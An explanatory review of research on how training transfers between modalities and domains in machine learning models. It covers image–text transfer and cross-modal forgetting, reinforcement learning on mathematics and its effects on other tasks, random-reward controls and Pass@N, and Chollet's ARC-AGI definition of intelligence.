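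"Unpaired" is a slightly generous description of this test. Gupta and colleagues generated sentences about each category, labelled them with it, and set the classifier's starting weights from the average of those sentences. The labels linked sentences about beagles to images of beagles, though not to any particular image. This is a realistic setup, but the labels provide much of the link between text and images that captions would. In another set of tests, without such labels in training, text still improved accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points.

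Gupta and colleagues also report that text on unrelated subjects gave no benefit. This need not contradict the experiment with repeated letters, because the two measured different things. Classifying a car requires knowing what distinguishes it from other cars, which only relevant text can supply. Any change that makes the shared layers easier to train may lower the error in reconstructing an image.

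Gupta and colleagues removed joint training altogether. They took the middle layers of BERT, an early Google language model trained only on text, and copied them into an image classifier. They added a new input stage for squares of pixels and trained the classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It beat the same classifier started from random weights, both when they trained all the layers and when they froze the ones from BERT. The frozen result is more interesting because layers trained only on language must have been usable for vision without further training. Roger and colleagues found the same for text and numerical series. However, random weights are a weak baseline, as the dispute over cellular automata showed. Shuffling BERT's weights within each layer, as Jiang and colleagues did with their own model's weights, would show how much of the benefit comes from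 what BERT had learned and how much from having weights of a suitable size.

### Teaching a finished model a new object

In all experiments that train a network on pictures and text at once, it is hard to tell whether learning transferred from one to the other. If the network sees elephants in both, it may get better at drawing them without using anything it learned by reading. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, avoided this problem by inventing things the network could not have encountered. They paired 56 computer-rendered objects with nonsense names and taught them to BAGEL, an already trained model that both reads and draws pictures. They trained one copy only to draw each object from its name and another only to name it from pictures, then tested each copy on the other task.

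Their measure, TransferRate, compares the gain from practising the other task with the gain from practising the tested one:

TransferRate = (score after the other task − original score) ÷ (score after direct training − original score)

A TransferRate of 0 means that nothing carried over, and 1 means that training on the other task helped as much as direct practice. The original model picked the right name from four options 24% of the time, compared with 52% for the copy trained to draw and 99% for a copy trained directly on naming. The TransferRate from generation to understanding was 0.36, so a little over a third of the possible gain carried over. From understanding to generation it was 0.54. The range for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.40, so the estimates are too uncertain to say that transfer is stronger in one direction.

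Qiu and colleagues found a clear difference in what transferred. They repeated the naming test without showing any options, by measuring how likely the model was to continue "This is a" with each of eight names. The copy trained to name the objects chose correctly 94% of the time. The copy trained to draw them scored 14%, the same as the original model and barely above chance. It could match a name to a picture when given both, but it couldn't produce the name. The copy trained to name the objects, however, could draw some of them.

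Many visual benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model may score well by recognizing a correct answer that it could not produce without the options. An apparent improvement in visual understanding might disappear if the model had to write its own answers.

Qiu and colleagues then investigated why some knowledge transfers and some doesn't. In BAGEL, drawing uses some weights that reading doesn't. When they trained only the shared attention layers, the model learned to name the objects almost perfectly but could draw hardly any of them. When they trained only the shared MLP layers, it learned to name them just as well, and 34% of its drawings were recognisable.

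The choice of layer also mattered. With all the weights frozen, the researchers altered the model's internal representation of a name so that it pointed towards the representation of the object's pictures. This change made 58% of the drawings recognisable when applied at the seventh layer. It had no effect at the fourteenth, although the two representations matched almost perfectly, evidently because too little processing remained after that layer to turn the name into a drawing. Training the weights to produce the same match worked at the fourteenth layer but not after the last one.

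The frozen-weight method succeeded on two of the four models tested. Those two read images through vision encoders trained to capture meaning, while the other two read them through codebooks designed to reconstruct pixels. Four models are too few to isolate the cause, since they differ in many other ways. But the amount of weight sharing doesn't by itself determine transfer. Reading and drawing images have 87% of their weights in common in Janus-Pro-1B and only 50% in BAGEL, yet BAGEL had the higher TransferRate in both directions.

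### Names and faces

Similar gaps appear when models learn more ordinary facts than a new object, such as people's names. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and generated 100 portraits and 100 written descriptions of each. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 model to name the people from portraits and another to name them from descriptions. They then tested both copies on naming the same people from new portraits and new descriptions.

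Both copies could apply the names they had learned in the other modality, but noticeably less accurately than in the one they had trained on. Names transferred better from portraits to descriptions than from descriptions to portraits. Using a new portrait or description in each round of training, instead of repeating one, raised accuracy everywhere but did not close the gap. Accuracy on descriptions was still rising when accuracy on new portraits had almost reached its maximum, so testing only in the training modality would have missed this improvement.

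Larger models did not transfer what they learned between modalities more efficiently. Wen and colleagues compared versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. The larger versions named more people correctly in both modalities, but accuracy in the untrained modality rose only in step with accuracy in the trained one. This counts against the expectation that transfer improves automatically with scale. Kareer and colleagues' robots did transfer more after broader training, but that experiment changed the variety of earlier experience, not the size of the model.

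Practice at describing additional captioned portraits in the same style made names transfer more readily between text and images, while practice on captioned everyday photographs made little difference. The model apparently needed practice at connecting pictures with words for this particular kind of content, rather than more general skill.

### Welsh without pictures

The weakest transfer comes from an attempt to teach a model Welsh. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-7B, which can both answer questions about pictures and generate them, on the Welsh edition of Wikipedia. They used low-rank adaptation, the method that Bereuter and colleagues applied to singing. The model had very little ability in Welsh before training, and its perplexity on unseen Welsh articles improved greatly, from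 40.7 to 9.6.

They then had it draw pictures from Welsh prompts and scored how well each picture matched the English version of the prompt. Before the training, Welsh prompts scored 15.7 points lower than English ones. Afterwards, the Welsh score had risen by 0.48 points, closing 3% of the gap. Only 18 of the 30 prompts improved, so this small gain may be due to chance. The model still did no better than guessing on simple yes-or-no questions about pictures, asked in Welsh.

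The experiment is weaker evidence against transfer than it sounds. Colasurdo and colleagues say that the model learned a collection of encyclopedia articles more than a language, and its Welsh was repetitive. The model was never trained to translate Welsh or follow instructions in it. A person who had spent a month reading Welsh articles without a dictionary or pictures might also struggle to draw from a Welsh description. The result does show that a large gain in predicting text need not help outside text.

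### Cross-modal forgetting

New training can also damage an ability in the other modality, which Colasurdo and colleagues call cross-modal forgetting. After any single round of training, they found almost none. Learning Welsh left picture generation and several standard benchmarks intact, and learning to draw in an anime style left the model's text intact. The damage came when they trained the same model on one subject after another:

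| Stage | Perplexity on Welsh | Perplexity on general English | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 13.7 | 48.1% |
| After Welsh text | 9.6 | 12.2 | 47.7% |
| Then anime pictures | 4,634 | 229.8 | 47.2% |
| Then medical text | 40.8 | 12.1 | 47.7% |

Training on pictures erased the Welsh the model had learned and badly damaged its English. Another round of text repaired the English but left its Welsh at the original level. In a second sequence, which began with medical text and ended with Welsh, training on anime pictures raised perplexity on medicine from 8.7 to 13,513. The Welsh training then brought it back to 10.9, better than the original model's 12.8, so some of the medical training may have survived.

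Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by only half a percentage point while perplexity on English rose nineteenfold. As with the nonsense names, the model's ability to choose between options was a poor guide to whether it could produce the words itself.

Colasurdo and colleagues blame the training objective, which controlled what the model drew during the anime stage but did not limit changes to its text. Training at a fifth of the speed reduced the damage about sevenfold but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions protected general English without harming the new drawing style. It did not preserve the Welsh, which the original model had never learned. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so their exact size means little, but the collapse occurred in both sequences.

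Qiu and colleagues found that just one round of teaching BAGEL to draw new objects in the usual way reduced its general ability to draw from text by 41%. Training only the internal match between names and pictures, at the fourteenth layer, reduced that ability by 0.1% and taught the objects better. New learning therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, but avoiding it took a method designed with knowledge of the network's internals.

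### Why joint training and later teaching disagree

Timing explains part of the difference. In joint training, an adjustment that helps with text but harms images is corrected as soon as the next images arrive, so the changes that last tend to be ones that work for both modalities. Training on one modality at a time removes that correction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by training networks on the same trillion tokens of language, visual understanding and image generation, either mixed together or in three separate stages. Joint training beat all six possible orders on visual tasks. Mixing in a little earlier data (12.5%) at each stage helped only slightly.

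They also argue that training should include images from the start, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their main test, networks that were given images later were also given fewer of them. In the larger test, which kept the number of image tokens equal, delaying images until 60% of the way through training lowered the score on visual questions only from 41.4 to 40.7. Mixing the modalities at some stage seems to matter more than starting with both.

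The two groups of studies also test different kinds of knowledge. Joint training mostly raises scores on broad benchmarks, where better reading or a better sense of space can help with thousands of questions. Later teaching usually involves arbitrary facts, such as what a nonsense name refers to. A model can't infer these from its other knowledge, so it has to carry over the exact association it was taught.

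An experiment with artificial scenes separates this factor from timing. The Meta and Oxford researchers trained networks jointly on drawing and describing simple objects, but removed one concept from one of the two tasks. A network that had seen the word "yellow" only in captions and questions could not draw yellow objects any better than one that had never seen it. Colours and shapes did not transfer from drawing to understanding either. Size, position and number, which are relations that apply to any object, did transfer from understanding to drawing.

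Testing the networks immediately also missed some of what they had learned. When the researchers restored the missing colour or shape and trained for another 2,000 steps, networks that had previously drawn it learned to recognise it much faster than networks that had never been trained on it, with average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher over this period. Training on Welsh might have given Janus-Pro a similar head start, which testing it on Welsh prompts straight afterwards could not reveal. Fine-tuning the Welsh-trained model and the original on the same few Welsh captions would show whether it had.

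## Training on mathematics and its effect on other tasks

Developers who train language models on mathematics hope the models will learn to break a problem into steps, try another method when one fails and check the result, and then do the same in programming, science and planning. Experiments since 2025 show that this training often improves performance on other tasks, though some abilities get worse. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model anything new.

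### Checked answers and copied solutions

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check a final answer cheaply. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often 16. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compares it with the rest of the group. Before any rescaling, the comparison is:

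advantage = the attempt's reward − the group's average reward

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program makes every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. It also clips the change so a single update cannot move the probabilities far. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

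Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to predict worked solutions token by token. These solutions usually come from a stronger model, and developers keep only those that reach the right answer. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce methods the model has never used, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that appear in the model's own attempts.

### The Transferability Index

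Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, audited more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. They tested each one on mathematics, on other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions or answering questions about a passage. Their Transferability Index compares a model's improvement outside mathematics with its improvement in mathematics:

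relative gain = (trained model's score − base model's score) ÷ base model's score

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

A positive index means that training on mathematics also improved performance on the other tasks. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine of the listed models fine-tuned on solutions had a negative index, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six listed models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index. But on other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine fine-tuned models had a positive index. Huan and colleagues' summary that most models fail to transfer their gains therefore understates transfer to reasoning tasks.

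These models also differed in size, training data and starting point. To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another from solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
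|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
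| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The index for tasks that need little reasoning is calculated from the last four rows. With reinforcement learning, the relative gains on these tasks were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The average relative gain on four mathematics benchmarks was 176%, and 52 divided by 176, as a percentage, gives an index of about 29.

Most of that 29 comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%. Without CoQA the index would be about 5. Dividing by the base score makes any benchmark on which the base model did badly dominate the average, and the model may have done badly only because it answered in the wrong form. Dividing by the mathematics gain also inflates the index when that gain is small. Another copy, fine-tuned on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its extended reasoning switched off, barely improved at mathematics.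 Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning, even though it got worse at programming and medical questions. The index is useful for telling positive from negative transfer, but its size means little.

HaluEval asks for a "Yes" or a "No", so guessing would be right about half the time. The fine-tuned copy's apparent forgetting on this test, where it scored 2.3%, must therefore come largely from responses that were not in the required form. Huan and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked for a resignation email. The fine-tuned copy preferred different words from the base model at 158 points in the response, often inserting "Wait" or "Alternatively" as if it were solving a problem, while the reinforcement-learning copy differed at 14. Fine-tuning had taught the copy a style of writing along with the mathematics, and the copy also used that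 style on tasks where it was harmful.

Across whole benchmarks, too, reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than fine-tuning did, which makes sense because the model was learning from its own writing. However, the two methods did not use the same amount of compute. Both went through the problems about one and a half times, but reinforcement learning generated 16 attempts at each problem every time, while fine-tuning used one ready-made solution.

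### A retest with two base models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues cast more doubt on the advantage of reinforcement learning. They trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from the same collection, then tested the trained models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen, base | Qwen, trained | Gemma, base | Gemma, trained |
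|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (correct refusals) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models' scores often moved in opposite directions, although both had trained on the same problems. This may be partly because Gemma had already been tuned to follow instructions and gained too little in mathematics to have much to transfer. Fine-tuning on solutions did more harm outside mathematics, lowering Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all of them.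 The solutions came from a Qwen model, which may be why they harmed Gemma more.

Several results contradict those of Huan and colleagues, even though both teams started from the same Qwen model and used similar settings. Instruction-following and the detection of false statements got worse after reinforcement learning, whereas Huan and colleagues had found that both improved. This time, fine-tuning on solutions also improved mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, with scores of 63.0% and 33.1% on AIME 2024. The base model scored 54.3% in planning, compared with the 10.7% that Huan and colleagues recorded. Using the higher figure would lower their index for other reasoning from about 80 to about 14. Modest gains and losses outside mathematics evidently depend a good deal on details of training and scoring.

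Some of the losses reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. One ToolUse problem asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model called the right tool once, correctly. The trained model made the same call, but then made up further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. It improved at programming, as one would expect, but it also did better at mathematics than the copy trained on mathematics alone, scoring 46.2% compared with 33.1% on AIME 2024 and 31.4% compared with 25.2% on AIME 2025. Both copies trained for 200 steps of 512 problems each, so the copy trained on both subjects spent less of its training on mathematics. This is therefore positive transfer even by the stricter standard of equal total data. The study reports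 only one run of each mixture, so the result needs repeating.

### How the gains grow with training

If gains outside mathematics grew predictably, developers could forecast them from short training runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted two curves to their scores, one that levels off and one that rises by a fixed amount each time computing doubles:

score = base score + (ceiling − base score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

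score = base score + slope × ln(compute ÷ reference compute)

B controls how sharply the first curve bends, and the midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. For Qwen trained on mathematics alone, the fitted slopes in the second formula imply that each doubling of compute added about 3.9 points on AIME 2024, 3.2 on planning and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.

The two curves were hard to tell apart over the first 200 steps, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while the model also trained on programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, so developers can forecast progress on the task they train on better than its transfer to other tasks.

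### Which domains need their own data

Training problems can also come from fields other than mathematics. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers. It covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output or the input it received) and questions about tables. Programs check most of the answers by comparing them with known answers or running code, and a small language model judges the science answers.

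Researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from each domain. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved readily even when the training problems came from another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on them directly. Training on code did little for simulation, although both involve programs. The pattern was much the same in a model with 32 billion weights.

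Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the difference comes from exposure in pre-training. In their view, Qwen had seen so much mathematics, code and science that almost any practice at reasoning could bring out its abilities in those domains, but it had weaker abilities in logic puzzles and had to learn them. This is plausible, but they did not measure or vary the exposure. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier benchmarks much more than on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and some of the logic and simulation tasks were harder still. Repeating the experiment on models such as DataDecide's, some of which never trained on code, would separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

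Harder source problems had mixed effects on transfer. After 200 steps on mainly difficult mathematics problems, the model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after the same training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises. Its score fell by 3 points on one benchmark of questions about tables and rose by 3.5 on another.

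A model trained on all six sets matched or beat models trained on a single domain. The mixed model trained on 18,000 problems, 3,000 from each domain, while each single-domain model trained on only 3,000, so the result shows that the domains interfered little with one another, but not that mixing is the best use of a fixed number of problems.

The final model, GURU-7B, trained on the whole collection and averaged 43.3% on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for the best rival of its size. Much of this lead comes from kinds of task that GURU-7B had trained on and its rivals had not. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, it scored 39.4%, while rivals that had not trained on such puzzles scored 1% or less. On the two benchmarks from outside its six training domains, it scored slightly below one of those rivals. The 32-billion-weight version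 led on both, though by only 0.2 points on one.

### Three distances within mathematics

A model that improves at mathematics may have learned a method that works on harder problems, or only how to solve problems like the ones it practised. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to distinguish these possibilities. The problems are generated from forty templates, each built around a particular method, so the researchers can control which methods the model practises. The benchmark tests three levels of generalisation.

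Exploratory generalisation means applying a practised method to a bigger case. A model might practise counting the rectangles that fit inside an octagon, then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. Compositional generalisation means combining two methods practised separately. For example, a model might learn to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of polynomials, then be tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

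Transformative generalisation requires a new approach because the one practised in training no longer works. In the training problems, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do case by case. In the test problem, it must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for large n, but it is easy to count the words possible with unlimited letters and subtract those that use a letter too many times. There are 3^n words in total, and only three of them use one letter n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

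Fine-tuned Qwen models improved notably on exploratory problems, only a little on compositional ones and hardly at all on transformative ones. By this measure, transfer weakened quickly, even within mathematics, as problems became less like those used in training. Sun and colleagues also found that the scores of the leading models of mid-2025 fell to nearly zero on the most complex versions of the problems. Some of these failures occurred because models avoided long calculations or abandoned a correct line of reasoning after too much checking, not because they lacked the method. The results for fine-tuned models are more direct evidence about transfer, because the researchers knew what those models had been trained on.

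### From games to mathematics

Games have less in common with competition mathematics than branches of mathematics have with each other. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. It was rewarded only for the result of each game, so it needed no mathematics problems or human examples. Because one player may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first, the training program compared each result with the average for that player's side.

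After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained by playing games, its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its score on AMC, a school mathematics competition, rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model averaged 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found reasoning patterns in the games that also appeared in the mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values, which is useful in both poker and probability problems.

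*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that take in images, where training on visual games improved performance on mathematics and on questions from several other disciplines. Both the prompts and the rewards affected the result.

This looks like far transfer, and the patterns Liu and colleagues describe suggest how it could happen, but other details of *SPIRAL* point to a simpler cause. The Qwen models may already have known the mathematics and needed practice at writing out their reasoning and finishing with an answer. Poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added very little, although Liu and colleagues suggest that each game develops a different skill. The gain was also about 10 points in both Qwen models but only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. If poker had taught a general skill in probability,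 Llama should presumably have gained more. However, training against a fixed opponent failed, which is evidence against the idea that any practice would have been enough.

### Random rewards

A gain from elicitation still counts as positive transfer, but it is much weaker evidence about general intelligence because the model already had the ability.

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from training with random or wrong rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that such training could substantially improve Qwen2.5-Math. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such reward schemes. The first rewards each attempt with a probability of 50%, whatever its answer. The second rewards only wrong answers, and the third rewards answers that match the model's most common answer when that answer is wrong. The random rewards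 in the first scheme contain no information about mathematics, so a model that improves under it must be drawing on something it already had.

Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math's scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that the training activates memorised answers, which it traces to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), using training data that its authors believe the model had never seen, argues instead that with random rewards the clipping step mainly changes the model's entropy, the degree to which it spreads its probability over different continuations. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers can score higher without learning anything. Suppose it gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and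 spreads the rest over many wrong ones. If it starts always giving its most common answer, it will be right every time on that problem, though it will be wrong every time on problems where its most common answer is wrong.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that the effect is strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, so these findings do not show that correct rewards are useless. They do weaken any claim of transfer that is based on a Qwen model and lacks a control with random rewards. Most of the gains from mathematics and games described above were found in Qwen models.

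### Giving the base model more attempts

Another way to look for elicitation is to let the base model try each problem many times. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, an untrained model with enough attempts should solve everything the trained one can. Researchers measure this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

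Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised the score for a few attempts but lowered it for many, and concluded that it added no new reasoning ability. In the same year, the *ProRL* study reported that longer training did extend what models could solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found examples of both when they trained Qwen on mathematics alone:

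| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (a synthetic puzzle) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The AIME figures are weak evidence. Each year's set has 30 problems, and the changes come from two problems lost in one set and two gained in the other. For three of those four problems, the change depends on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would be right at least once on about 64% of the problems. The BoxNet result is more convincing, and it is also a case of transfer because the training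 contained only mathematics. Adding programming problems to the training raised the BoxNet score further, to 67%.

Training can also stop a model from solving problems it could solve before. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, the model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. However, the trained model solved another problem, about switching on lamps, 74 times, which the base model never did.

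The GURU models show that model size and sampling settings also affect whether a trained model outperforms its base model over many attempts. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's base version caught up with it at 64 attempts, while the larger model stayed ahead throughout. With many attempts at Zebra puzzles, both trained models solved more than their base models, although they had been trained directly on those puzzles. More random sampling also raised the models' scores when they had many attempts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, as the limit of what a model can do.

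### Choosing among existing strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also examined how the model solved problems. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, and used another language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, half of the base model's responses searched a sorted list and the rest used two other methods. After training, all 16 searched the sorted list.

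However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to that question. This is weak evidence of a new skill, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be absent from 16 responses about 44% of the time.

Their mathematical model explains how training could change scores in either direction without creating any strategy. It treats each response as a choice of strategy followed by an answer:

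probability of a response = probability of choosing the strategy × probability of the answer, given that strategy

Under their assumptions, long training by reinforcement learning leaves the model using only the strategies that the training problems most support, counting each training problem by its similarity to the new one. The survivors keep their original proportions:

chance of a valid strategy after training = base probability of strategies both supported and valid ÷ base probability of all supported strategies

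Suppose that, on a new problem, the base model chooses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and training keeps only A and B. The probability of B rises from 30% to 37.5%, which helps if only B works. If only C works, the model can no longer solve the problem and appears to have forgotten how. In this theory, fine-tuning on solutions tends to discard more strategies, because it keeps only those the solutions happened to demonstrate.

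The theory can explain transfer, forgetting and changes in Pass@N with one mechanism, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derive the two growth curves from it. But it starts from a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot predict new ones. It shows only that elicitation is a possible cause of these results.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

More attempts by the base model will not settle the dispute. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 0.29%, and reinforcement learning might only have amplified a skill it already had. A better test would be to remove every use of a particular method from a model's pre-training text, so that the base model cannot already know it.

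They could then train copies of this model on mathematics problems that require the method, each for the same number of training steps. One copy would receive correct rewards, a second random rewards, and a third rewards only for reasoning at length and formatting its answer correctly. A fourth would learn from written solutions, in case the others never discovered the method. The test problems would require the same method but come from another field, such as scheduling. Their answers would be too long to guess, and graders would also check the working.

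If the training only elicits abilities, the first three copies should improve by similar amounts, and none should use the missing method. If the first copy discovers the method in mathematics and then uses it in scheduling, while the second and third do not, it has learned a skill and transferred it. If only the fourth copy uses the method in scheduling, the skill can transfer, but reinforcement learning did not find it. None of the studies of mathematics, GURU or games combined these controls. The BoxNet experiment comes closest, since the base model rarely solved the puzzles and the training included none of them, but it had no copy trained with random rewards.

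## ARC-AGI and the learning of new tasks

The experiments on mathematics could not show whether training had taught the models anything new, because nobody knew what the base models could already do. One way to avoid this problem is to test a system on tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. AI researcher François Chollet proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), along with a definition of intelligence to justify it. The test, originally named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI and is in its third version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs it and publishes the scores.

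### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He does not count skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce skill at a task by writing their own knowledge of it into the program or by training the program on an unlimited supply of examples. Either way, the system may become excellent at the task and still be unable to learn a different one.

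His formula adds up contributions from many tasks. In outline, each task contributes:

value of the task × expected value of (skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

Skill is the average score on new cases of the task. The other three quantities inside the brackets are proportions, which Chollet measures by the length of computer programs. He starts from the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of this program that the system effectively contains before any practice. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, divided by the length of the same program. A repeated example counts again only if the system did not fully absorb it the first time.

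Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that solves the task that would still be missing given the untrained system and the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so "true if above zero" is about the simplest rule that fits. That rule fails on a third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one would have been right. If the simplest rule had also worked on the third point, the difficulty would have been zero, and success would have earned no credit.

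For a given skill and difficulty, halving the total of priors and experience doubles a task's contribution. Nobody can calculate the quantities exactly, since no general method can find the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet's formula gives higher scores to systems that learn a lot from little information, whatever the source of that information. On this view, the range of tasks a system can already do does not count as intelligence. A system that could do every task before practising would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise. Transferred knowledge also lowers the score. When a network that has learned speech picks up singing from a few songs, its knowledge of phonemes counts as a prior, so it scores lower for the same knowledge that made learning quick. Chollet's basic setup assumes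 that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors, though he says one could extend it to a system that keeps learning.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet also holds that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks. For example, people are very good at finding short routes through a handful of points but bad at finding the longest one.

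### A puzzle in words

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer cell by cell. The grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The puzzles use no words or familiar pictures. They assume only knowledge that Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, considers innate in people: the basics of counting and geometry, that objects hold together and persist, and that some things pursue goals.

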